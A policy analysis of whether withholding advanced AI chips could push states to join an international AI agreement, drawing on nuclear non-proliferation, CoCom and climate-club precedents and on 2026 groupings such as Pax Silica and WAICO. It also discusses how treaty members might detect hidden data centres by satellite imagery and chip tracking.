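**Pakistan** acquired the means to make bomb fuel and then sold them. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exemption like India's and did not get one, but China, a member of the group, has continued to supply it with nuclear technology. Gheorghe writes that China's transfers undermine one of the group's key rules, that members should not sell nuclear technology to states outside the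 NPT.

**Israel** bought its reactor from France in the 1950s, before there was a treaty to join. It has never built a nuclear power station, so suppliers had little left to withhold that it urgently needed.

**North Korea** joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which were never delivered. The promise of reactors persuaded North Korea to sign but did not secure its compliance. It announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

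**South Korea** is the best example of a state that joined a treaty to get nuclear supplies. It ratified the NPT in April 1975, while it was trying to buy a Canadian reactor and Canada was pressing it to join. It was also negotiating for a French plant to extract plutonium. The United States persuaded France to withdraw that offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactor. The United States also threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade with it. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

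### Could states build centrifuges anyway?

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier atoms move outwards and the gas near the centre is slightly richer in uranium-235. Engineers pass the gas through many machines in turn.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuges and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled parts. According to Jenkins, 13 of the 20 states in the study built enrichment plants on their own. Nextgov's *Expert*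 (2014) reports 14 countries and 21 programmes, so the count depends on how one classifies them.

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary engineering tools became good enough to make a centrifuge. American estimates from the 1960s, published by the National Security Archive, were that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years, and they assumed it would need help from a more advanced country. Kemp says Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because their governments could not run a research programme well.

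Most countries that could make centrifuges never made a bomb. Kemp's examples include Italy and Sweden. He therefore attributes their restraint more to political ties, the absence of a serious threat and the stigma of nuclear weapons than to a shortage of equipment, and he urges governments to address the reasons states want the bomb. He would still keep export controls, which force a state to spend time developing and repairing its own machines and limit its access to better centrifuges and to other ways of making bomb fuel.

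Kemp's finding applies only partly to AI chips. A basic centrifuge needs tools that many countries have, whereas ASML's machines need thousands of specialised suppliers, and China has still not matched them. But his reasoning also depends on the requirements for a bomb staying the same while countries' abilities improved. The requirements for training a model of a given ability are falling, so members trying to keep outsiders below a fixed danger level would face the problem Kemp describes sooner than the nuclear suppliers did.

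### Did suppliers or sanctions stop more bombs?

Gheorghe gives the suppliers more credit than Kemp does. She used records in eight languages to list the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. She argues that buyers get dangerous technology on easy terms when suppliers compete, and that only the great powers can stop this competition, by making suppliers follow common rules. They do this best when there is only one great power, and worst when there are several who are bitter rivals.

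| Period | Relations among the great powers | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Intense American-Soviet rivalry, no supplier group | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Milder rivalry, joint supplier group | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | United States dominant | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

The rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every eight, and then to one in 24 years. The pattern fits the theory, but ten states are too few to rule out other causes. Early (2020) suggests two other causes in *Article Review 136*. Treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew stronger throughout the period, regardless of which countries were the great powers. Suppliers also learned from India's test which technologies were too dangerous to sell, and would be unlikely to forget this even if great-power rivalry returned.

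One of Gheorghe's own cases shows that suppliers could still compete by offering looser inspection. In 1978, two years after the group adopted its rules, Romania bought shielded chambers for separating plutonium from a French company, which offered a lower price and looser inspection than its American rival. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. The supply rules prevented Romania from expanding this work, but it decided to keep to a civilian programme only after a revolution overthrew its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. His fall may have mattered as much as the restrictions on supply.

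The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the failures of American sanctions are easier to see than their successes. Suppose ten states consider building a nuclear bomb and the threat of sanctions stops nine from starting. The tenth goes ahead, suffers sanctions and gets its bomb. Anyone who counted only the sanctions imposed would find a success rate of zero.

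Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the idea with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions. He found that after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way. According to Miller, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did from then until 2014.

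There were exceptions among the programmes already under way. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a threat can halt an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had not expected sanctions. Taiwan gave up its programme, but Pakistan eventually got the bomb. As with India in 2008, Washington put a more urgent goal ahead of non-proliferation, setting aside its sanctions on Pakistan for most of the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

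The American threats and the suppliers' group both date from the mid-1970s, so their effects are difficult to separate. Reviewing Miller's later book in *Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) broadly accept that sanctions worked but note how many other policies changed at the same time. In South Korea, for example, the United States used sanctions and supplier coordination at once, and Gheorghe cites the case as evidence for coordination while Miller cites it as evidence for sanctions.

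The three researchers disagree about what happens when a willing seller exists. Gheorghe thinks sanctions will then probably fail, as they did with North Korea and Iran after Pakistan supplied both countries. Miller would reply that North Korea and Iran were too isolated to have much to lose, and that the threat of sanctions worked on allies. Kemp goes furthest, arguing that a state can make at least basic centrifuges without a seller.

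Miller's account best explains why so many capable states never tried, and Kemp's interviews and examples support it. But those states feared losing all American trade and military protection, and an AI agreement that withheld only chips would threaten much less. Gheorghe's evidence is more useful for the states that did try, because it shows how much a single uncooperative supplier can undo.

Miller (2019) recommends that governments lift sanctions promptly once a state makes a deal, and that they prioritize the nuclear issue over other disputes instead of demanding change on many issues. Similarly, a non-member that agreed to regulate its AI developers would need assurance that members would not then withhold chips over other disputes, such as trade or human rights.

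### CoCom and Soviet computers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the closest precedent in technology because it restricted computer exports. It began work in 1950 without a treaty and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Members agreed which weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China, and any member could block an exception. They set performance limits for computers and raised those limits as ordinary machines became faster.

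The embargo helped keep Soviet computing behind. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies began copying IBM's System/360, which IBM had been delivering since 1965. The copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet factories later copied American minicomputers and microprocessors too. The embargo was only one reason for the lag. Central planning gave factories little incentive to improve their products, and engineers who were copying a foreign machine were unlikely to surpass it.

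Members often disagreed. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter limits that then applied to China because it wanted the trade, and other members followed. In the early 1980s Norway's Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers. Both countries were members, and the sales became known only years later.

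CoCom provides little evidence on whether exclusion makes states join, because for four decades its members set no conditions that the Soviet government could have met to regain access. This changed when the Cold War ended. In 1992 members removed Hungary from the list of embargoed countries after it adopted its own export controls. They dissolved CoCom in 1994, and Russia helped found its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996. Access to technology was an incentive for Hungary, but it had already broken with the Soviet bloc.

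### When exclusion worked, and whether AI chips fit

Cutting off outsiders most reliably led them to join earlier treaties when joiners had a substitute for what they gave up, few countries controlled the supply, joining imposed little burden, and no rival seller was willing to supply states that refused.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | NPT and suppliers' group | CoCom |
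|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for what joiners give up | Other refrigerants | Conventional weapons | American protection, for allies | No membership on offer |
| Few suppliers | At first | No | Yes, but more by the 1970s | Yes, for the best computers |
| Low cost of joining | Yes, with payments and extra time | Yes, for states without the weapons | Yes, except for states with nuclear rivals | No membership on offer |
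| No rival seller | Largely | Largely | No, after Pakistan began to sell | No, the Soviet bloc made its own |
| Who stayed out | Nobody | A few states, mostly with hostile neighbours | Four nuclear-armed states and South Sudan | The embargoed states, until the Cold War ended |

The more an AI agreement forbids, the less we can infer about its chances from the success of the Montreal Protocol. Under that treaty, a refrigerator maker could switch gases and sell much the same product. AI developers could also continue much as before under Belfield's plan, which lets members train large models if they accept audits and tests. MIRI's draft would let members keep existing models but prohibit much stronger ones, which have no obvious substitute.

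AI chips meet the condition of having **few suppliers** better than any of the precedents. About five governments control the hardest steps in making them, and no other country can yet supply equally good chips in quantity. The nuclear record suggests using such a position early. By the time the nuclear suppliers' group adopted its rules in 1976, India had already tested a nuclear device, and the newer sellers included, by Gheorghe's count, China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany.

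**What joining would require.** A country without large AI developers would mostly have to accept inspections and pass some new laws. Members could cover the expense, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, and O'Keefe's shared benefits would help do this. China and the United States would have to limit an industry that both consider vital to their security, so their position is closer to India's in 1974 than to that of a country phasing out CFCs. A state whose neighbour stayed outside would also hesitate to join, as Egypt and Israel have with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

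The condition that outsiders have no rival seller to turn to fails if China stays out of the agreement. China could supply a small country without giving up much, as Pakistan did when it supplied centrifuges to Iran and North Korea. It would also have more to offer than Pakistan did, including finished AI models.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The nuclear record offers some support, because the United States and the Soviet Union ran the suppliers' group together despite their rivalry. Andrew Coe explains in the roundtable on Miller's book that this suited both because if either had let its friends have the bomb, the other would have done the same, and both would have lost influence over their allies. The United States and China could reason the same way about supplying AI chips to their partners. But the superpowers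 set up the nuclear group during a thaw in the Cold War, a year after India's test had shown them that openly traded nuclear technology could lead to a bomb. According to Gheorghe's theory, such an agreement becomes harder to reach as the rivalry between its leading members grows.

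## Would losing access to chips make states join an AI agreement?

A government deciding whether to join would compare what it could have inside the agreement with what it could have outside. Joining pays if

value of a member's chips + added safety + other benefits − cost of inspection and limits > value of a non-member's chips.

The value of chips here means what a state gains from using them, minus what it pays for them. A non-member's chips are those it makes, rents, smuggles or buys from a seller outside the agreement. By withholding chips, members shrink the right-hand side, at most to zero.

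A government can get most of an agreement's safety benefit without joining, because if members stop anyone from training a dangerous model, people in non-member states are safer too. Only the safety that depends on its own decision is a reason to join. For a country without large AI developers, that is close to nothing. For the United States or China, it may be the strongest reason to join, because each might limit its AI development only if the other did.

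A state that joined would have to pass new laws, admit inspectors to its data centres, and give up whatever profits or military options the limits rule out. MIRI adds that members would have to pay for monitoring non-members, which would be hardest for small countries with small intelligence services. It expects the founding members to cover much of this expense in the early years. Companies in a country about to join would also lobby against joining, for fear of cheaper competitors outside the agreement. A company that hoped to build superintelligence would oppose joining because it stood to collect the profits but would not have to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

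### Three invented cases

Nobody has measured these values, so the numbers below are invented only to illustrate how the comparison works. They are in billions of dollars a year. The rich importer resembles the UAE or Saudi Arabia, the large middle power resembles India or Brazil, and the state with its own chip industry resembles China.

| | Rich importer | Large middle power | State with its own chip industry |
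|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a member's chips | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Added safety and other benefits | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of inspection and limits | 5 | 18 | 50 |
| Net gain as a member | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Outside, while a major supplier keeps selling | 18 | 27 | 54 |
| Outside, when every foreign supplier refuses | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Outside, when a rival sells chips worth half as much | 10 | 15 | 30 |

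None of the three states joins while a major supplier stays out of the agreement and keeps selling chips. Once every foreign supplier refuses to sell to states outside the agreement, the importer and the middle power join. If a rival supplier then offers chips worth half as much as the members', the middle power leaves, because being outside is now worth 15 to it and being inside is worth 14. The importer stays because it gave up little by joining.

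A state prefers to stay out of the agreement once it can get a large enough share of the value of a member's chips elsewhere. That share is its net gain as a member divided by the value of a member's chips, which is 16 ÷ 20 = 80% for the importer, 47% for the middle power and 33% for the state that makes its own chips. Low-cost obligations and payments to members therefore protect an agreement against rival sellers. Paying the middle power another $2 billion a year would bring it back in.

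None of the chip offers in the table would persuade the state with its own chip industry to join, because its factories already give it half of what members could supply. It might join if its membership persuaded a rival power to accept the same limits. If that raised the value of added safety from 10 to 25, the state's net gain would be 35 and it would join.

### Getting past the first few members

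The economist Scott Barrett studied this kind of threat in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). In his model, countries trade with one another and share a public good, such as a clean atmosphere, which each would like the others to provide. If members refuse to trade with non-members, the harm to a country that stays out depends on how many others have joined. An outsider loses nearly all its trade when there are many members, but when there are few, most of the world's trade is outside the agreement and the ban hurts the members most.

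The result is two stable outcomes, one in which hardly any countries join and one in which they all do. To reach the second, Barrett recommends a minimum-participation clause, under which the ban starts only after enough countries have signed, so that no country suffers for joining early. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause. If the clause works, members never have to carry out the ban, though they must be willing to.

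For AI chips, which states join matters more than how many. If the ban took effect only once the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had joined, it would cover nearly all of today's advanced supply. If China is to be a member, Taiwan would have to take part by some arrangement other than signing. Members could also require China to join before the ban starts, which would remove the most likely rival seller, but China could then block the ban by staying out.

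### When the obligations get heavier

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no club that cut emissions much was stable in his simulations of 15 regions. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff was not enough to do that.

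The same relationship between burden and penalty would hold for an AI agreement, but with less room to increase the penalty. Nordhaus's club could raise its tariff, whereas a state cut off from chips can never lose more than the chips are worth to it. If the middle power's costs in the table rose from 18 to 33, it would stay out even if it could get no chips at all. An agreement with heavy obligations therefore needs other inducements. MIRI, whose draft has the heaviest obligations, would add economic sanctions and visa bans for reluctant countries that already hold many chips. It argues that most of these countries depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

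A tariff can also benefit the country that charges it, through revenue and lower import prices, whereas a country that embargoes chips earns nothing and loses the sales.

### Trading technology for restraint

Barrett and Nordhaus deal with countries that would rather let others bear the cost, but China might also win the race that an agreement is meant to slow. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this situation with two states, a leader and a laggard, both heading for a breakthrough called transformative AI. In each round a state can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. The leader can also share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

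In one possible bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently.

Whether the leader and the laggard both prefer the deal depends on the gap between them. In one example, the deal holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard would rather race because it has a fair chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather share nothing because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires high stakes. When they reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader would not share at any gap. They also find cases where a large gap is enough by itself, because small advances are worth so little that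 a distant laggard gives up.

Offering the laggard money fails in some cases where sharing technology works. A laggard that takes money and stops research falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this, so it never agrees. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard can always start racing again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the agreement.

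A yearly supply of chips would have some of the same effect, since a laggard with modern chips could return to the race. But the chips would also make it easier to cheat during the deal. Export controls imposed before a deal have a less obvious effect in this model, because widening the gap may make China more interested in a deal and the United States less. The model has only two players and no way to measure a real "discovery", so we cannot use it to judge whether the present gap between the two countries is too wide, too narrow or about right.

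In one extension of the model, the deal holds for some parameter values even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. If that is realistic, members could sometimes accept lighter inspection than they would like, which would make the agreement less burdensome to join.

### What members may do with their chips

The table assumes rules like Belfield's, which let members train the largest models if they accept audits and tests, so a chip is worth nearly as much inside the agreement as outside it. MIRI's draft would only let members run existing models and train small ones, so the same chip would be worth less to anyone who wants to train larger ones.

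If half the value of the middle power's chips came from being able to train frontier models, MIRI's rules would cut the chips' value from 30 to 15 and the state's net gain from membership to −1. It would then stay out even if every supplier refused to sell to it. The rich importer might use its chips mostly to host data centres and run other developers' models. If it lost a quarter of their value by joining, it would still gain 11 as a member, compared with 2 outside the agreement.

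A rival's chips would also come without the members' limits. A government that wanted its own frontier model might prefer Huawei's slower chips to faster American ones that it could use only for existing models.

MIRI would answer that its agreement presupposes leaders who fear superintelligence, and that such leaders would value safety much more highly than is assumed in the table. That is a good answer for the United States and China. But a small state that shared the fear could still refuse to join and leave the work to others, unless it thought its refusal would lead more governments to refuse. MIRI does expect reluctance to spread this way, through companies worried about competitors outside the agreement.

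### Would suppliers carry out the threat?

A non-member may doubt that members would refuse to sell chips to a rich customer. Kazakhstan, for example, plans a site with 100,000 GPUs and a $10 billion investment. If members refused such sales, a few companies and the governments that tax them would lose revenue, while everyone would benefit from the added safety. Each supplying government would therefore prefer that another government refuse the sale.

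Members lose little by refusing to sell chips to outsiders while chips are scarce, but they will lose more if production catches up with demand. They could commit to the ban in advance by making it automatic, or by requiring several governments to consent to any exception. Neither measure would help if all the large members changed their minds together, as the nuclear suppliers did when they exempted India from their export rules.

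### Would access last?

The promise of chips may be as doubtful as the threat to withhold them. Suppose every foreign supplier refuses non-members, and a state that joins pays all the costs of membership but has only a probability p of actually getting the chips. With the numbers in the table, the importer joins if

20p + 1 − 5 > 2, or p > 30%,

and the middle power joins if 30p + 2 − 18 > 3, or p > 63%. American terms for the sale of chips have changed so often since 2022 that a cautious government might not put the probability that high.

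In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its promise because the laggard can go back to racing. States with no large AI developers cannot make that threat. They may have something else members need, such as Kazakhstan's minerals or the Gulf's capital, and they can keep a second supplier in reserve. Members could make the promise more credible by publishing the only grounds on which they may stop deliveries and letting an outside panel decide disputes. None of the designs includes such a panel for non-members or for members accused of breaking the rules.

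### Haves and have-nots

An agreement that leaves a few countries with the leading AI companies and limits everyone else is open to the charge of discrimination. The NPT drew the same charge while it was being drafted. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Stafford and Trager recount how other states, including American and Soviet allies, refused to accept a permanent division without getting something in return. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology.

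The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite as a dissenter, argues that the United States did not consider itself bound by the guarantee to help states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it shared technology with some states that never joined the treaty. Still, states without the technology had enough bargaining power to change the treaty because several could have built a bomb within a decade, whereas few countries have that kind of power over AI.

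Many governments already object to depending on other countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan called for every country to have the chance to build its own digital infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. O'Keefe proposes giving the states that would receive benefits a large part in shaping the agreement from the beginning. That addresses the objection better than payments alone, but the founders would have to share control of the rules before they knew which states would accept them.

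### Benefits that a state keeps when it quits

O'Keefe worries that states could leave with what they were given, and each delivery of chips adds to what a state could keep. If members sent the middle power 20,000 H100s a year and it quit after three years, it would keep 60,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 19 days at MIRI's assumed speed.

If members hosted the chips and gave a state remote access, they would not lose the chips if the state quit. But a government would value this access less than chips of its own, because members could cut it off. That power protects members if a state quits, but it also weakens their promise to keep providing access. Delivering chips in smaller, more frequent batches would limit how much each side could lose if the other broke its promise. Members might also give the most valuable chips only to states with a long record of compliance, although new members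 have the most reason to doubt the agreement.

Nuclear aid offers some evidence on how often recipients misuse such help. Several studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of them also found that states that joined the NPT were less likely to have a weapons programme. This may be because help is safer when it is tied to membership, or because the states that joined were the least interested in a bomb.

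### Pax Silica

Two international AI groupings formed in 2026, one led by the United States and one by China. They are early evidence of what attracts governments to such groupings, though neither requires members to limit their AI development in return for chips.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to cooperate on investment, technology protection and supply chains. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners, but this does not give those partners a right to buy it. The declaration does not require anyone to regulate AI developers.

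Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) found that Washington seemed to choose Pax Silica members for what they could contribute, such as chip manufacturing in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, and money and energy in the UAE and Qatar. Members get a "concierge" service that helps them buy American AI products. But their own companies appeared ineligible to take part in the export packages the Commerce Department promotes. At the time, Taiwan and the Netherlands were partners but had not signed.

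Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Germany, Kazakhstan and the European Union among the members in June, when 35 countries also signed a looser statement on AI opportunity. By October, Pax Silica had 25 signatories.

On 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and proposes five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Two of the five governments that control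 the hardest steps in chipmaking, Taiwan and the Netherlands, did not sign.

The funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of a $250 million fund announced in March the government had appropriated or spent. The State Department has separately invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama and costing up to $50 million. Such a system could help members notice smuggled chips, but Bureaucracy Times found no confirmation that anyone had won the contract.

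Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the November declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). Critics describe the NPT in much the same way.

### China's alternative

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. A month later, WAICO had 38 members, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). It still had 38 when China ratified the agreement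 in November, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

China appeals to states that dislike American conditions. In a position paper it took to the United Nations in July, it argued that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own path in technology. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, which is a small offer compared with a large data centre.

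China's published models may be worth more to most members than the training places, but access to future models is not guaranteed. Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). China could therefore also withdraw its offers to a government that had turned to it to escape American conditions.

The growth of the two groups is weak evidence about whether states would accept inspection in return for chips. Joining either group places almost no limits on a government's own AI industry, so even a small benefit is enough to satisfy the inequality.

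### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration about three weeks before it became a founding member of WAICO. RUSI notes that in October it was still the only country in both. Kazakhstan has large mineral reserves that Washington wants, and it depends on American chips. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and its main Kazakh-language models are based on weights that Meta published. China supplies other parts of its AI infrastructure.

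The US government responded by drafting a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the government meant to send it.

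RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described the same pressure on Kazakhstan, but the country does not seem to have lost any chips as a result. In November AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) reported that Firebird, an American data-centre developer, had obtained an export licence for 45,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If they are GB300s, which the project's plans include, they equal more than 90,000 H100s, nearly double what the Diffusion Framework would have let an ordinary middle-tier country buy in three years. AiSeek relies on a single source and does not make clear when the government granted the licence, so the decision may predate the dispute.

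### Does access to chips depend on membership?

On the public evidence, access to advanced chips depends on American export licences, which countries can get without joining Pax Silica. Kazakhstan was already waiting for a licence for its first supercomputer in 2024, a year before the initiative existed. Euronews' *Data Centre Valley* (2026) reported Kazakhstan's agreements with Firebird on 16 June, about nine days before the summit at which the country joined. Armenia was not on The National's list of members in June, but Firebird opened a large AI data centre there in August under an American licence (Constantin, 2026, *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical*).

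Membership also does not remove the need for a licence. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but the American export rule that took effect four days later still requires licences for advanced chips going to all three. The rule exempts American-owned buyers in Singapore because of the company's nationality, not because Singapore signed.

Officials may still favour members when deciding individual cases. Kazakhstan's reported licence is consistent with that, but it could be explained more simply by the fact that an American company was building the data centre. There is no known case of the United States refusing chips to a country for staying out of Pax Silica or joining WAICO.

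The draft letter, as written, would not change this. A country that chose WAICO would lose its place in the American coalition, along with help buying AI products and shared investment opportunities. But the letter, as Reuters described it, does not threaten any country with the loss of its chips.

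## What could members do if a non-member built up a large stock anyway?

A non-member would not have to declare its chips to the agreement's members or allow inspections, so members would have to find the chips from outside and then decide how far to go to stop their use. They could probably find the largest sites, but a strict cap would also forbid sites too small to find reliably. Members could respond with anything from withholding spare parts to bombing data centres. The responses most likely to stop a project quickly are also those that break international law or could start a war.

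### What members could see from outside

Big cooling fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help analysts recognise a large AI data centre from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count and measure the fans to estimate the computers' power use, and from that the number of chips. They expect about 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

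The method also works in countries that don't admit inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate one site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had catalogued sites that held an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not hidden, because the researchers concentrate on the United States and the biggest sites.

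Satellites are better at following a known site than at finding an unknown one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Construction changes a large area over many months, whereas a finished data centre looks much the same from week to week. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. Members could check a non-member's public claims in the same way, but a site completed before they started looking would be harder to assess.

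### How small a site could escape notice

Scher and colleagues estimate that detection is likely down to around 10,000 chips, but their estimates partly assume a government that helps with the search. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well each detection method would work as sites get smaller. They too found that most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be detectable if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

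Larger sites are easier to spot mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings. The training times below use MIRI's assumed speed.

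| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | What an image would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 12 days | Very large cooling plant and a substation |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 116 days | Cooling equipment too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.2 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 32 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

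Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis. In that analysis, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

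A cap of about 3,200 H100-equivalents, at which a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a year, is therefore well below the size members could count on finding. A state could also spread a larger stock over several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centres with around 5,000 chips each might together do a large training run. Partly for this reason, it recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

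Purchase records could show that chips were missing even if nobody knew where they were. If members had sold a country 60,000 chips before the cut-off and could locate only 45,000, they would know to look for the other 15,000. Smuggling and local production would make that number less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further research to leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

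Members could also learn about a secret data centre from the people involved. Building one takes chip dealers, cooling engineers and electricians as well as AI researchers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret project, and to their family. A small site would be harder to discover this way because it employs fewer people who could report it. Members might also notice if a group of experienced AI researchers moved to a non-member, because there are so few of them.

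### Hiding a site on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively concealed its chips, members could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed.

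Such a cluster would release about 150 to 200 megawatts of heat. The warming of the water is roughly

heat released ÷ (heat capacity of the water × width × depth × speed of the current).

A 200-megawatt underwater cluster 100 metres wide would warm the surrounding water by only 0.3°C if the heat mixed through 10 metres of water in a gentle current of 0.17 metres per second. A satellite couldn't distinguish that from natural variation. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the cluster, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters.

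Building and maintaining the cluster would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. Faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 H100s, about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour, and many common faults require a technician to reseat or clean a connection by hand.

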